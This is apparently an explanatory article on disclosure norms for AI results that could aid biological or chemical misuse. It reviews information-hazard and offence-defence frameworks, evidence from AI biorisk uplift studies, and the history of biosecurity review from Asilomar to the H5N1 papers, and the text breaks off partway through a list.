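# Publishing AI results that could be misused: norms for disclosure, and the Spiez Laboratory's expert conferences

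## What it means to publish or withhold a hazardous AI result

Scientists normally publish their findings, which lets others check, repeat and build on them. Some findings in artificial intelligence (AI) are useful to science but could also help someone cause harm. In 2022, for example, scientists reported that drug-discovery software could also propose toxic chemicals. A team with such a result must decide whether to publish all, part or none of it, often without a law that settles the question. Norms for disclosure are the habits, review procedures and rules that have developed for making this decision. Life scientists have debated these norms for decades, much longer than AI researchers have.

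### Terms

Knowledge or a tool is "dual use" when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, applies the term to both biotechnology and AI. At an April 2025 US National Academies workshop on publishing computational biology, participants gave the example of the 3D printer, a general-purpose machine that can also make guns. The workshop proceedings, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), record the views of individual speakers rather than a consensus, but this example is hard to dispute. The term is so broad that reviewing every dual-use paper would mean reviewing much of science.

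Biosecurity policy therefore works with a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). The National Academies quote the definition from a US policy of May 2024, which an executive order rescinded a year later. It covers life-science research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The phrase "little or no modification" excludes research that would need years of further work before it could hurt anyone. The definition also excludes research whose misuse no competent reviewer could have foreseen at the time.

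An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the evidence, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. It lists information hazards as one reason it is hard to assess how much AI adds to biological and chemical risks. Evaluators report their results in varying detail and sometimes entirely withhold those they consider too sensitive.

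Those evaluators produce capability results, which are published findings about what an AI system can do. A result can be a measurement, a demonstration or the system itself, and these differ a good deal in what they give a reader. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That finding contains no protocol, so a malicious reader learns at most that such a system might be worth asking. A demonstration usually comes with a description of the method, and a released system lets the reader repeat the demonstration. Researchers can also reduce the hazard before they have anything to publish by measuring how much a model helps with a harmless substitute task, such as making a pharmaceutical.

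### The parts of a release

Publishing AI research includes more than putting a paper in a journal. Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-chaired the National Academies workshop, also counted preprints (papers posted online before peer review), code repositories, data portals, conference talks, blogs, social media posts and material that gets out unintentionally. A typical project has at least six parts that researchers can release or withhold separately.

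The headline finding is the claim that a system can do something. A team can announce only that claim, but then nobody can check it. Competent rivals will still learn from the announcement that the thing is possible.

The method describes how the team got its result. It is the easiest part to trim because authors can write it at any level of detail, from one sentence to step-by-step instructions. Trimming achieves less when a skilled reader could work out the missing details alone.

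There are two kinds of data, the data used to train a model and the output it produced. Both are stored in files separate from the paper, so the paper can describe a dataset without attaching it. For a hazardous result, the output may be more sensitive than the training data, because a list of designs reveals more than a statement that the model produced some.

Code is the set of programs that train or run the model. A reader who has the code doesn't need to rewrite these programs, but reproducing the trained model also requires the data and enough computing power.

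A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they hold what it has learned. Anyone who downloads them gets the model's abilities without having to repeat or even understand the training. An "open-weight" model is one whose developers offer its weights for download. The developers can't recall the weights afterwards, and users can remove many of the model's safeguards.

A developer can let people use a model without releasing any of this. It keeps the weights on its own computers and accepts queries through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The developer can then filter questions and answers, keep records and close accounts. It can also admit only users it has vetted, which is known as managed access.

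The parts of a result are harder to separate in practice than in theory, and withholding one part protects only to the extent that people can't rebuild it from the rest. At the National Academies workshop, Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology discussed the option of releasing a model while withholding some of its data. She said that the missing data makes the model less useful for good purposes, such as designing countermeasures, while a determined adversary could retrain it on other data.

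The custom is also to release everything. Feilim Mac Gabhann of *PLOS Computational Biology* told the same National Academies meeting that 98 per cent of studies in the field's journals share their code. Journals generally expect data and code, and Valda Vinson of *Science* said authors ask for exceptions on three grounds: intellectual property (which editors often reject), privacy, and biosecurity. Editors typically handle biosecurity requests case by case. A team that wants to withhold something for safety reasons must therefore justify an exception without revealing what it wants to withhold.

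An important difference between publishing and withholding is that only withholding can be reversed. According to the National Academies, many workshop participants stressed that dissemination is instantly global and permanent. A team that withholds a model's weights, by contrast, can still release them next year.

### Language models and biological models

Which part of an AI result is hazardous depends on the kind of model. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), an early attempt to classify these models, distinguishes large language models from biological design tools. It defines large language models as tools trained primarily on natural language, which can provide scientific information, use online resources or instruct research. Biological design tools learn from biological data and help to design new proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink also counts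 as design tools those models that are built like language models but learn from and write genetic sequences.

"Biological AI model" is a slightly broader term than his. It covers any model trained mainly on biological data, such as sequences or structures, whether it designs something or only predicts. A general-purpose language model answers questions on almost anything, including biology. The developer of a commercial chatbot can withhold an answer by training the model to refuse or by filtering its output, but for a specialised biological model that people download and run themselves, the decision is mostly whether to withhold the weights.

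Bengio and colleagues report that most biological AI tools are open-weight. One exception is AlphaProteo, a protein-design tool that Google DeepMind restricts to selected researchers. Bengio and colleagues also cite Webster and colleagues (2025), who judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. These are judgements about potential, not records of harm, but they suggest that it is too late to withhold many existing tools.

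The two kinds of model have also become less distinct since 2023. Bengio and colleagues describe general-purpose AI agents that operate specialised biological tools for a user, and chat interfaces that let people without training use design software. They found little research on how much difference this makes, and call the effect on overall risk unclear. A team that releases a specialised model today can't assume that only specialists will use it.

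### Designs and physical things

A biological or chemical model produces text or numbers, such as a sequence, a structure or a predicted property. Researchers call such work *in silico*, as opposed to "wet lab" work, in which people handle actual materials. Before the output can have any physical effect, somebody has to select candidates, obtain materials, make the candidates and test whether they behave as predicted. Bengio and colleagues write that AI-generated designs frequently fail to work as intended, and that only real-world testing identifies the ones that work. Stuart told the National Academies workshop that the designs "are really just generating hypotheses that are on a computer", and that the worry begins when someone carries them into the physical world.

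The scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reach a similar view from chemistry. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they list historical barriers to the illicit production of highly toxic chemicals: the need for tacit knowledge (know-how acquired through practice and seldom written down) and for access to materials, equipment and supply chains, none of which a computed design supplies. In a discussion of AI-enabled biological threats, the University of Cambridge notes a debate over whether computed toxic designs have much practical use, given how many toxins are already well known.

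A design is not yet a physical hazard, but that doesn't make it harmless, and most people who draw the distinction don't claim it does. The OPCW advisers warn that AI planning tools can lower some of the technical barriers and save time. They also point to cloud laboratories, commercial facilities where machines carry out experiments on instructions that customers send over the internet. The physical work still happens at the provider's facility, but the customer no longer needs a laboratory. Many designs fail, but Bengio and colleagues observe that testing a batch of AI-generated candidates is much faster than working designs out by hand.

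The risk is also cumulative. According to the National Academies' summary, computer work typically poses no danger alone but can become concerning in combination with other data and tools. Several participants wanted dissemination policies to consider what a new output would enable when combined with everything already public. This is sensible but difficult, because authors would have to assess a whole literature as well as their own paper. Stuart proposed a more tractable conditional rule, based on what a design is meant to do and how easily and accurately a laboratory could make it. In one participant's example, experts would review the work before publication if a model could design a novel pathogen with high fidelity. A rule like this ties the decision to the current gap between designing something on a computer and making it in a laboratory, which is better than assuming that the gap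 will stay as it was in April 2025.

### The two weapons conventions

Two treaties ban the weapons at issue. Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to acquire them, according to the summary in *Biological Weapons Convention* by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counts 190 member states by the end of 2025. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which the OPCW implements, contains a parallel undertaking for chemical weapons, and toxins made by living things can fall under both treaties. Both define weapons mainly by their intended use rather than by a list of forbidden substances. The BWC's definition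 is intentionally broad and depends on hostile intent, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit (NTI, 2025). The CWC treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include research, according to the treaty text published by the OPCW.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) don't specify what a scientist may publish, because their prohibitions depend on purpose and a published paper reaches readers with many different purposes. According to UNODA, the BWC commits its members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful ends, and the OPCW notes that the CWC encourages a similar exchange. The treaties' obligations fall on states and reach individual researchers mainly through national law. Bengio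 and colleagues still caution that someone who carries out or publishes a study of AI assistance in weapons development could inadvertently violate national security law or the conventions themselves. But authors can't submit a manuscript to a treaty body for a ruling, and the OPCW's advisers state that their organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

### Who can influence a release

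Several people and institutions each control part of the decision to publish or withhold a hazardous AI result. Funders can attach conditions before any work begins. Researchers decide what work to do and what to write down, and their university or institute can require a review. A preprint server can decline to post a manuscript, and a journal can reject it or ask for cuts. A company that owns a model decides who gets the weights or an account. Governments can fund, classify or regulate the research.

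These powers don't let journals control whether a hazardous result becomes public. A journal can't take down a code repository when it rejects a paper, and the preprint may have been online for months before an editor sees the manuscript. Authors may also publish elsewhere after a rejection. Participants raised this possibility at the National Academies workshop, and it was one reason many of them wanted risk assessment much earlier than submission. Editors consult several experts in borderline cases, but Vinson told the National Academies meeting that "as journals, we don't really have a good general solution".

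Arms-control specialists have no formal place in this chain, though they know things about weapons that most AI developers don't. The OPCW advisers recommend partnerships with publishers, journals and AI researchers so that the groups at least talk to each other. The Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical hazards, regularly hosts such conversations. It also advises national authorities and international organisations on arms-control treaties, according to its *About us* page. Its conference series, described in *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026), looks at how converging fields of science may affect the BWC, the CWC and export controls.

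## How the harm and benefit of publishing are weighed

Authors, editors, funders and companies that face a hazardous result must compare a possible harm with a likely benefit, and they can rarely quantify either. Philosophers and governance researchers have proposed ways to structure the comparison. Since 2023, other researchers have tried to measure how much AI helps people plan or carry out dangerous biological work, which is one part of that comparison.

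### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed types of information hazard, three of which bear directly on publishing. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a well-prepared reader can work them out. Sometimes just showing that something is possible creates this hazard. An attention hazard comes from pointing to information that is already public.

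Someone who wants to do harm has many options and must search for a good one. An expert who publicly names the most worrying option shortens that search, even if every fact the expert cites is years old. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Because of it, a paper can add risk even when, as authors often say in their defence, everything in it was already in the literature.

These types correspond fairly well to the parts of a release. A file of model outputs can be a data hazard, the headline finding can be an idea hazard, and a press release about either adds an attention hazard. Cutting the methods section therefore solves only part of the problem. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it infers that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher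 tried to ban it. A team that announces it is withholding a dangerous result takes a similar risk.

Bostrom didn't try to estimate how common or serious these hazards are, or to compare them with the benefits of information. An editor therefore can't justify withholding a paper just because it fits a category on his list. For example, almost any warning about a weakness is an attention hazard, including most safety research.

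### What attackers and defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) wrote *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* after OpenAI had held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear of misuse. They examined one part of the weighing, namely whether publishing research gives more help to people who would misuse it or to people who would prevent the misuse. They called this the offence-defence balance of knowledge, adapting a term that international relations scholars use for the relative ease of attack and defence.

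To judge how much a publication would help attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask what attackers would know without it. Some could make the discovery themselves, and others could get it from fellow attackers. If most potential attackers would have the knowledge anyway, publication changes little. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this only by the most capable attackers, because a state intelligence service may be able to reproduce a result without the paper, while many less capable groups can't.

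Researchers often argue that a rival group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument when weighing harm and benefit. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, since otherwise every team can justify publishing by pointing to another. This is a good rule for a field that is writing its norms, but it is less convincing for a single team that knows a rival will post the same result next week, because holding back would delay the harm by only a week.

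The other question about attackers is how well they can use new knowledge. They have to notice the research and understand it. They may also need a lot that the paper doesn't provide, such as money, equipment and skills. Defensive research can help them too, since the design of a detection system is useful to someone who wants to evade it.

Together, these two questions suggest that a publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone differs for each part of a release. A new scientific insight matters most to highly skilled people who nearly discovered it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled people, because experts can rewrite it from the paper, and trained weights matter most to people who can't afford the training.

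For defenders, the framework starts with the same two questions and adds three more:

- How many more people will work on a fix because of the disclosure?
- Does an effective fix exist? The weakness may be superficial, or it may be part of how the system fundamentally works. Some attacks are so powerful that they overwhelm any defence.
- How quickly and cheaply can the fix spread? The owner of a website can change its code in one place, but other fixes require millions of people to act.

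A warning is also worth less when defenders already know of the danger, as when a technology has only one obvious misuse. It can be very valuable when there are many hidden weaknesses and it identifies a particular one. The larger the possible harm, the larger the net benefit or net harm of publishing.

### Why software is a favourable case

Programmers who find a security flaw usually tell the vendor, wait a while and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe think this custom makes sense because conditions in software favor defenders in nearly every respect. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw without help, since finding software flaws is normally easier than making scientific discoveries.

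In some other fields, the misuse of published research is harder to defend against. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and fully effective countermeasure short of abandoning master-key systems, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Such disclosures were normal in computer security, the field he came from, but locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Research on making pathogens can be harder still to defend against, because some viruses resist vaccination, as HIV has for decades. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter.

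Shevlane and Dafoe worried that AI researchers had adopted the software custom without checking whether it suited AI. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. They cited criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and giving up that habit would be disruptive. Software that detects fakes helps only to a degree, because attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it on phone calls might require surveillance and would sometimes flag real speakers. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

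That conclusion is based mostly on fake text and speech, so it doesn't apply directly to biology and chemistry. A hazardous design resembles their virus example, in which a defence may take years or never arrive. But somebody still has to make a designed molecule or organism before it can do harm, which gives defenders another chance to intervene, whereas a faked voice does its damage as soon as the victim hears it. Bengio and colleagues describe efforts to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which a limited number of suppliers can do on everyone's behalf. A disclosure that improves such screening may help defenders more than attackers, but one that reveals a gap nobody can close probably won't.

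By design, the framework also covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents, and leaves out the benefits of science other than security. Shevlane and Dafoe say that these general benefits could outweigh a net loss of security, so an editor who used only their questions would reject too many papers.

### The unilateralist's curse

A team that weighs all this carefully may not be the only one with the result. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that when several people can each take a step that affects all the others, and each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best. This happens even if they all sincerely want the common good, because the person who acts tends to be the one who most underestimates the harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with a similar problem in auctions, the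 "winner's curse". The winning bidder valued the item more highly than anyone else, and so may have paid too much.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose ten teams hold the same result, which is too dangerous to release, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one team releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With twenty teams it would be 88%. Even if each team were wrong only 1% of the time, the chance with ten teams would be nearly 10%. If one of the original ten teams were careless and wrong half the time, the chance would rise from 65% to 81%.

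The obvious remedy, letting anyone with doubts stop a release, has the same flaw in reverse. Suppose ten reviewers look at a harmless paper, any one of them can block it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The chance that at least one blocks it is again about 65%. This matters more if most papers are harmless. If 10 papers in 1,000 were truly hazardous (another invented figure), a single-reviewer veto would wrongly block about 645 of the other 990. Reviewers do make errors, since experts reached opposite judgements about research on H5N1 bird flu and later about a Microsoft study of protein design.

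In theory, a vote would work much better. If six of the ten reviewers had to agree to block a paper, the chance of wrongly blocking a harmless one would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

These figures assume that people make mistakes independently, but scientists in the same field often don't, because they read the same literature and share many assumptions. If all ten teams always made the same mistake together, the chance of a wrongful release would be 10% instead of 65%. But a vote among ten reviewers who shared a blind spot would also go wrong 10% of the time, instead of once in 7,000. A review panel therefore gains more from a member with a different background, such as an arms-control specialist, than from another expert in the same subject.

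The example also assumes that the teams ignore each other. A team that knows nine others have the same result and have kept quiet has good reason to doubt its own optimism. But silence may only mean that nobody else has made the discovery. In the journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom and his co-authors argue that people in this position should, roughly, lean towards what the group would decide.

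Writers on LessWrong, an online forum, have disputed parts of this argument. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw inherent in agents. That fits the example above, where the trouble comes from teams that take their own judgement at face value. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and observes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop someone else. This warning is fair for science, where one person has often been right against the consensus, but it is weaker for a hazardous AI result, because a wrongly blocked paper can still be published later, while publication can't be undone.

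### The case for openness and the case for restraint

The most familiar argument for openness is that it lets other scientists check the work, and this applies to research on risk as much as to any other kind. In 2026, for example, researchers with access to the records of a large laboratory trial found that it had undercounted an important type of failure, which nobody could have found from the headline figures. This finding changed what the trial's result meant.

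The second argument for publishing is that it helps defenders. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model that writes fake news, reasoning that malicious actors could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. The argument is stronger in biology if the same tools also produce countermeasures. Bengio and colleagues expect AI tools for detecting pathogens and developing vaccines and drugs to be a key protection, especially since current safeguards on AI models are limited. Withholding a model may therefore keep it from the people who would use it to develop defences.

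Equity also matters, because a vetting scheme can easily favour applicants from well-known institutions in rich countries. In a foreword to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists "responsible openness" of AI models and fair access to computing power and data among the Global South's needs. The Biological Weapons Convention's call for the fullest possible exchange of peaceful science has a similar aim.

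Openness also gives governments and DNA suppliers early warning of capabilities they need to prepare for, and it lets outsiders see a laboratory's projects and hold it to account for them. Shevlane and Dafoe raise the point about accountability, although they are generally sceptical that openness makes AI safer.

The case for restraint starts from the fact that a team can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. This is a reason to wait even when the expected outcomes of publishing and withholding look equal, provided the team is likely to learn something in the meantime. It is a weak reason for an indefinite delay with no plan to learn more.

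Restraint in publishing also matters more when there are no other safeguards against misuse. A chatbot's developer can add filters after release, as long as it hasn't released the weights. But Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological tools, of which only 3% had safeguards of any kind, so for most of them the only safeguard is the decision whether to publish.

The cases for and against publishing often concern different parts of a release, which reduces the conflict between them. Early warning needs the main finding and perhaps some evidence for it. Replication needs the method and data, though not necessarily for every reader. The arguments from defence and equity support releasing the model itself, so they do conflict with the case against publishing.

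### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Weighing harm against benefit requires at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is, but nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance of misuse from a one-in-ten-thousand chance by reading a manuscript. That difference can decide whether a team should publish. Suppose a release would bring 10 units of benefit and misuse would do a million units of harm. The expected harm is 1 unit at the lower probability, so the team should publish, but 100 units at the higher one, so it shouldn't.

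Bengio and colleagues describe the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. Evidence is especially hard to get in biology and chemistry, because much of the relevant data is classified and the law limits which experiments researchers can run. Evaluators have tested chemical risks less than biological ones, and they tend to test one tool at a time, although a real project might combine several. Bengio and colleagues can't say whether existing tests overestimate or underestimate the danger.

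Sceptics have drawn a stronger conclusion from the same gaps. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence for two fears, that chatbots would help people plan biological attacks and that specialised tools would help them make new biological agents. They found that the research was at an early stage, often speculative and sometimes vague about its methods. The lead author worked at the research arm of Cohere, a language-model company, and many of the co-authors were at universities.

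Only four studies of chatbots were available. In the first, from 2023, small groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack, but the researchers had no comparison group that used only the internet. RAND, a US research organisation, added that comparison with 45 participants and found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them with biology doctorates, and also found none. The AI company Anthropic reported "minor uplift" (uplift is the extra help a person gets from AI) but didn't state how many people took part. The same contractor was involved in the last three studies. None of the four tested whether anyone could carry out the plan.

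Peppin and colleagues also found no known case in which someone had used a biological AI tool to cause real harm. They concluded that harm from AI in biology was a future risk and not an immediate threat, but that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Their criticism of the methods is still fair, but their conclusion that the threat was not immediate is less secure. Small studies that find no significant effect can easily miss a real one, and the conclusion was about the models of 2024, which are now well out of date.

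In a February 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (4.16 times, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, the novices with language models also beat experts working without AI. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The groups were small, with 10 people on the written questions and 47 on the programming tasks. The models often did better alone than when a novice used them, which suggests that the participants didn't use them as well as they could have.

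Answering questions is different from doing laboratory work, however. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot study with untrained employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, treats real uplift as a gain in practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested for such a gain on a much larger scale in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus.

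Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI came to find it less helpful over the eight weeks.

The AI group did somewhat better on most of the tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the plausible values range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

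The trial is the best public evidence so far on novices. It makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it can't exclude a moderate one. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less than it did at the bench. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

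The trial also doesn't settle why the novices failed. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, which a chatbot's text conveys badly. If so, better models might not change much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the tasks. They work at RAND and at SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. Before any bench work, participants had to make a choice that a model could in principle have made for them. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Many of the others had received wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that these participants might have failed at the bench anyway. But the 2026 models they tested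 no longer made several of these mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience. They are also affiliated with SecureBio, and other SecureBio staff worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues, so these are not three independent opinions. However, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese-language article on AI and biological weapons, reports that quite a few scientists consider present measures sufficient.

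Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly enables beginners or makes people with expertise more efficient. Hong and colleagues admitted only people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so their trial didn't test the second possibility. That possibility deserves attention because the five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists who were using its Claude chatbot for research, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*.

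The evidence is therefore better than it was in 2024, when Peppin and colleagues called it thin. Researchers can now put rough limits on how much a particular generation of chatbots helps a particular kind of person. But an author or editor needs to know how much one more paper or model would add to what chatbots and the existing literature already offer, and none of these studies measured that. For now, reviewers can answer Shevlane and Dafoe's questions in words and compare one release with another, but a precise probability of harm would be a guess.

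Hong and colleagues had to make such a judgement about their own trial, since its results could also interest people who might misuse them. They asked a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks of publishing, and the board approved publication. Two board members represented organisations that had funded the work, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

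## How biology and chemistry came to review hazardous research

Since the 1970s, biologists have been setting up boards like the one Hong and colleagues consulted, usually just after a public quarrel. At first these boards judged only whether a risky experiment was safe to do. Biologists did not seriously consider whether the results were safe to publish until much later, and the procedures for deciding that have worked less well.

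### Asilomar and the rules for experiments

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is known as recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a harmless laboratory bacterium might acquire a dangerous gene and escape. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the danger, and as far as anyone knows their colleagues complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

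They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, riskier work needed better containment, and a few experiments would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the world's biomedical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976 and required its grant recipients to follow them. Universities set up biosafety committees to apply them. NIH has revised the guidelines many times but did not propose replacing them until August 2026, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). The draft would cover all biohazards and cut the paperwork for low-risk research.

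Asilomar is a weak precedent for publishing decisions, although scientists still invoke it when a technology frightens them, and an anniversary meeting in 2025 produced an appeal about AI and biology. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda and dealt with accidents. Nobody there proposed keeping a result secret, and the pause itself began with a published letter. The field was also small and depended on a few public funders, so a condition on grants applied to almost all the relevant researchers.

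The argument about secrecy came from the physical sciences. At the National Academies workshop on computational biology, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University recalled a 1982 committee that considered whether open American research was helping the Soviet missile programme. The committee concluded that the United States would be safer staying ahead through open science than trying to keep its science secret. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a version of this view as official policy. The government would classify research that needed secrecy and, as far as possible, leave other fundamental research unrestricted. This left very few options between classification and open publication, which became a problem in 2012.

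### The editors' statement and the Fink report

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The attacks changed how people saw biology journals. Earlier that year, an Australian team had reported that it had unexpectedly made a mouse virus more lethal. In 2002 an American team reported in *Science* that it had made poliovirus artificially, and a congressman introduced a resolution criticising the journal for printing the paper.

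Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reports from a press conference in Denver on the joint statement that a group of 32 journal editors released on 15 February 2003, before Congress acted. They asked other editors to take security seriously and to design procedures for reviewing sensitive manuscripts. They also wanted papers to keep enough detail for independent verification but omit any information that would endanger the public. An editor can't do both with a truly hazardous method, because the detail that lets a colleague repeat the work would also help an attacker. The group left this conflict to the individual editor, who might sometimes conclude that the harm outweighed the benefit and should then ask for changes or decline the paper.

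The statement set no threshold for harm and named no body for editors to consult. Ron Atlas, president of the American Society for Microbiology, said it couldn't be done "by one country alone" and asked all journals to join. Most did not formally do so. When David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals in 2011, fewer than one in ten of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use research. Few had handled such a paper in the previous five years, so the lack of a policy may have seemed harmless.

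In 2004, a National Academies committee led by Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review because they might lower the barriers to biological weapons, such as work that would make a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. The list defined experiments by what they might achieve. Much of the trouble with list-based rules started when governments later combined it with lists of organisms.

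Fink's committee wanted scientists to review such work at several points, from the university before the experiment to the journal before publication. It preferred that scientists govern themselves rather than be bound by new laws, and it proposed a national board to advise everyone involved. The US government created that board in 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only make recommendations. Its voting members were mostly senior scientists, with some experts in security and law, and federal agencies were represented by non-voting officials.

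In 2005, the government asked the board about papers on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The board recommended publishing them with added text explaining the benefit to public health. Two years later, it proposed the definition of dual-use research of concern that later US policy relied on. Until 2011, it had never advised a journal to withhold anything.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that occasionally infects people. By early 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had recorded fewer than 600 human cases, but about 60% of them were fatal. The virus hardly ever passed from one person to another, which had prevented a disaster. In 2011 two teams, both funded by the NIH, found that altered H5N1 viruses could spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his team's paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University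 of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo submitted his to *Nature*.

Fouchier had described the result at a conference in Malta that September, so the main finding was public before any security review of the manuscripts began. In the autumn the US government asked NSABB to review both papers. The board unanimously advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. The government announced this recommendation on 20 December 2011, and the Department of Health and Human Services passed it on to the authors and editors as a request. The department could not compel them to comply, because the work was unclassified and one of the laboratories was in the Netherlands.

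The board was mostly concerned about the size of the possible harm. A pandemic of a virus anywhere near as deadly as H5N1 would be a catastrophe, and nobody could withdraw the details after publication. Board members called the situation another Asilomar moment. Because they accepted that the research had value, they wanted the full papers to reach health officials and scientists with a genuine need, and they asked the government to set up a way to share them.

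The editors, Bruce Alberts at *Science* and Philip Campbell at *Nature*, would consider redaction only if there was a workable plan for giving the missing details to people who needed them. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this type of experiment to allow time for discussion, but the pause lasted a year.

No workable plan appeared. Several problems got in the way:

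- US export rules exempt research that anyone can read. Once authors hold details back, the exemption may no longer apply, and emailing the full paper to a colleague abroad could require a licence.
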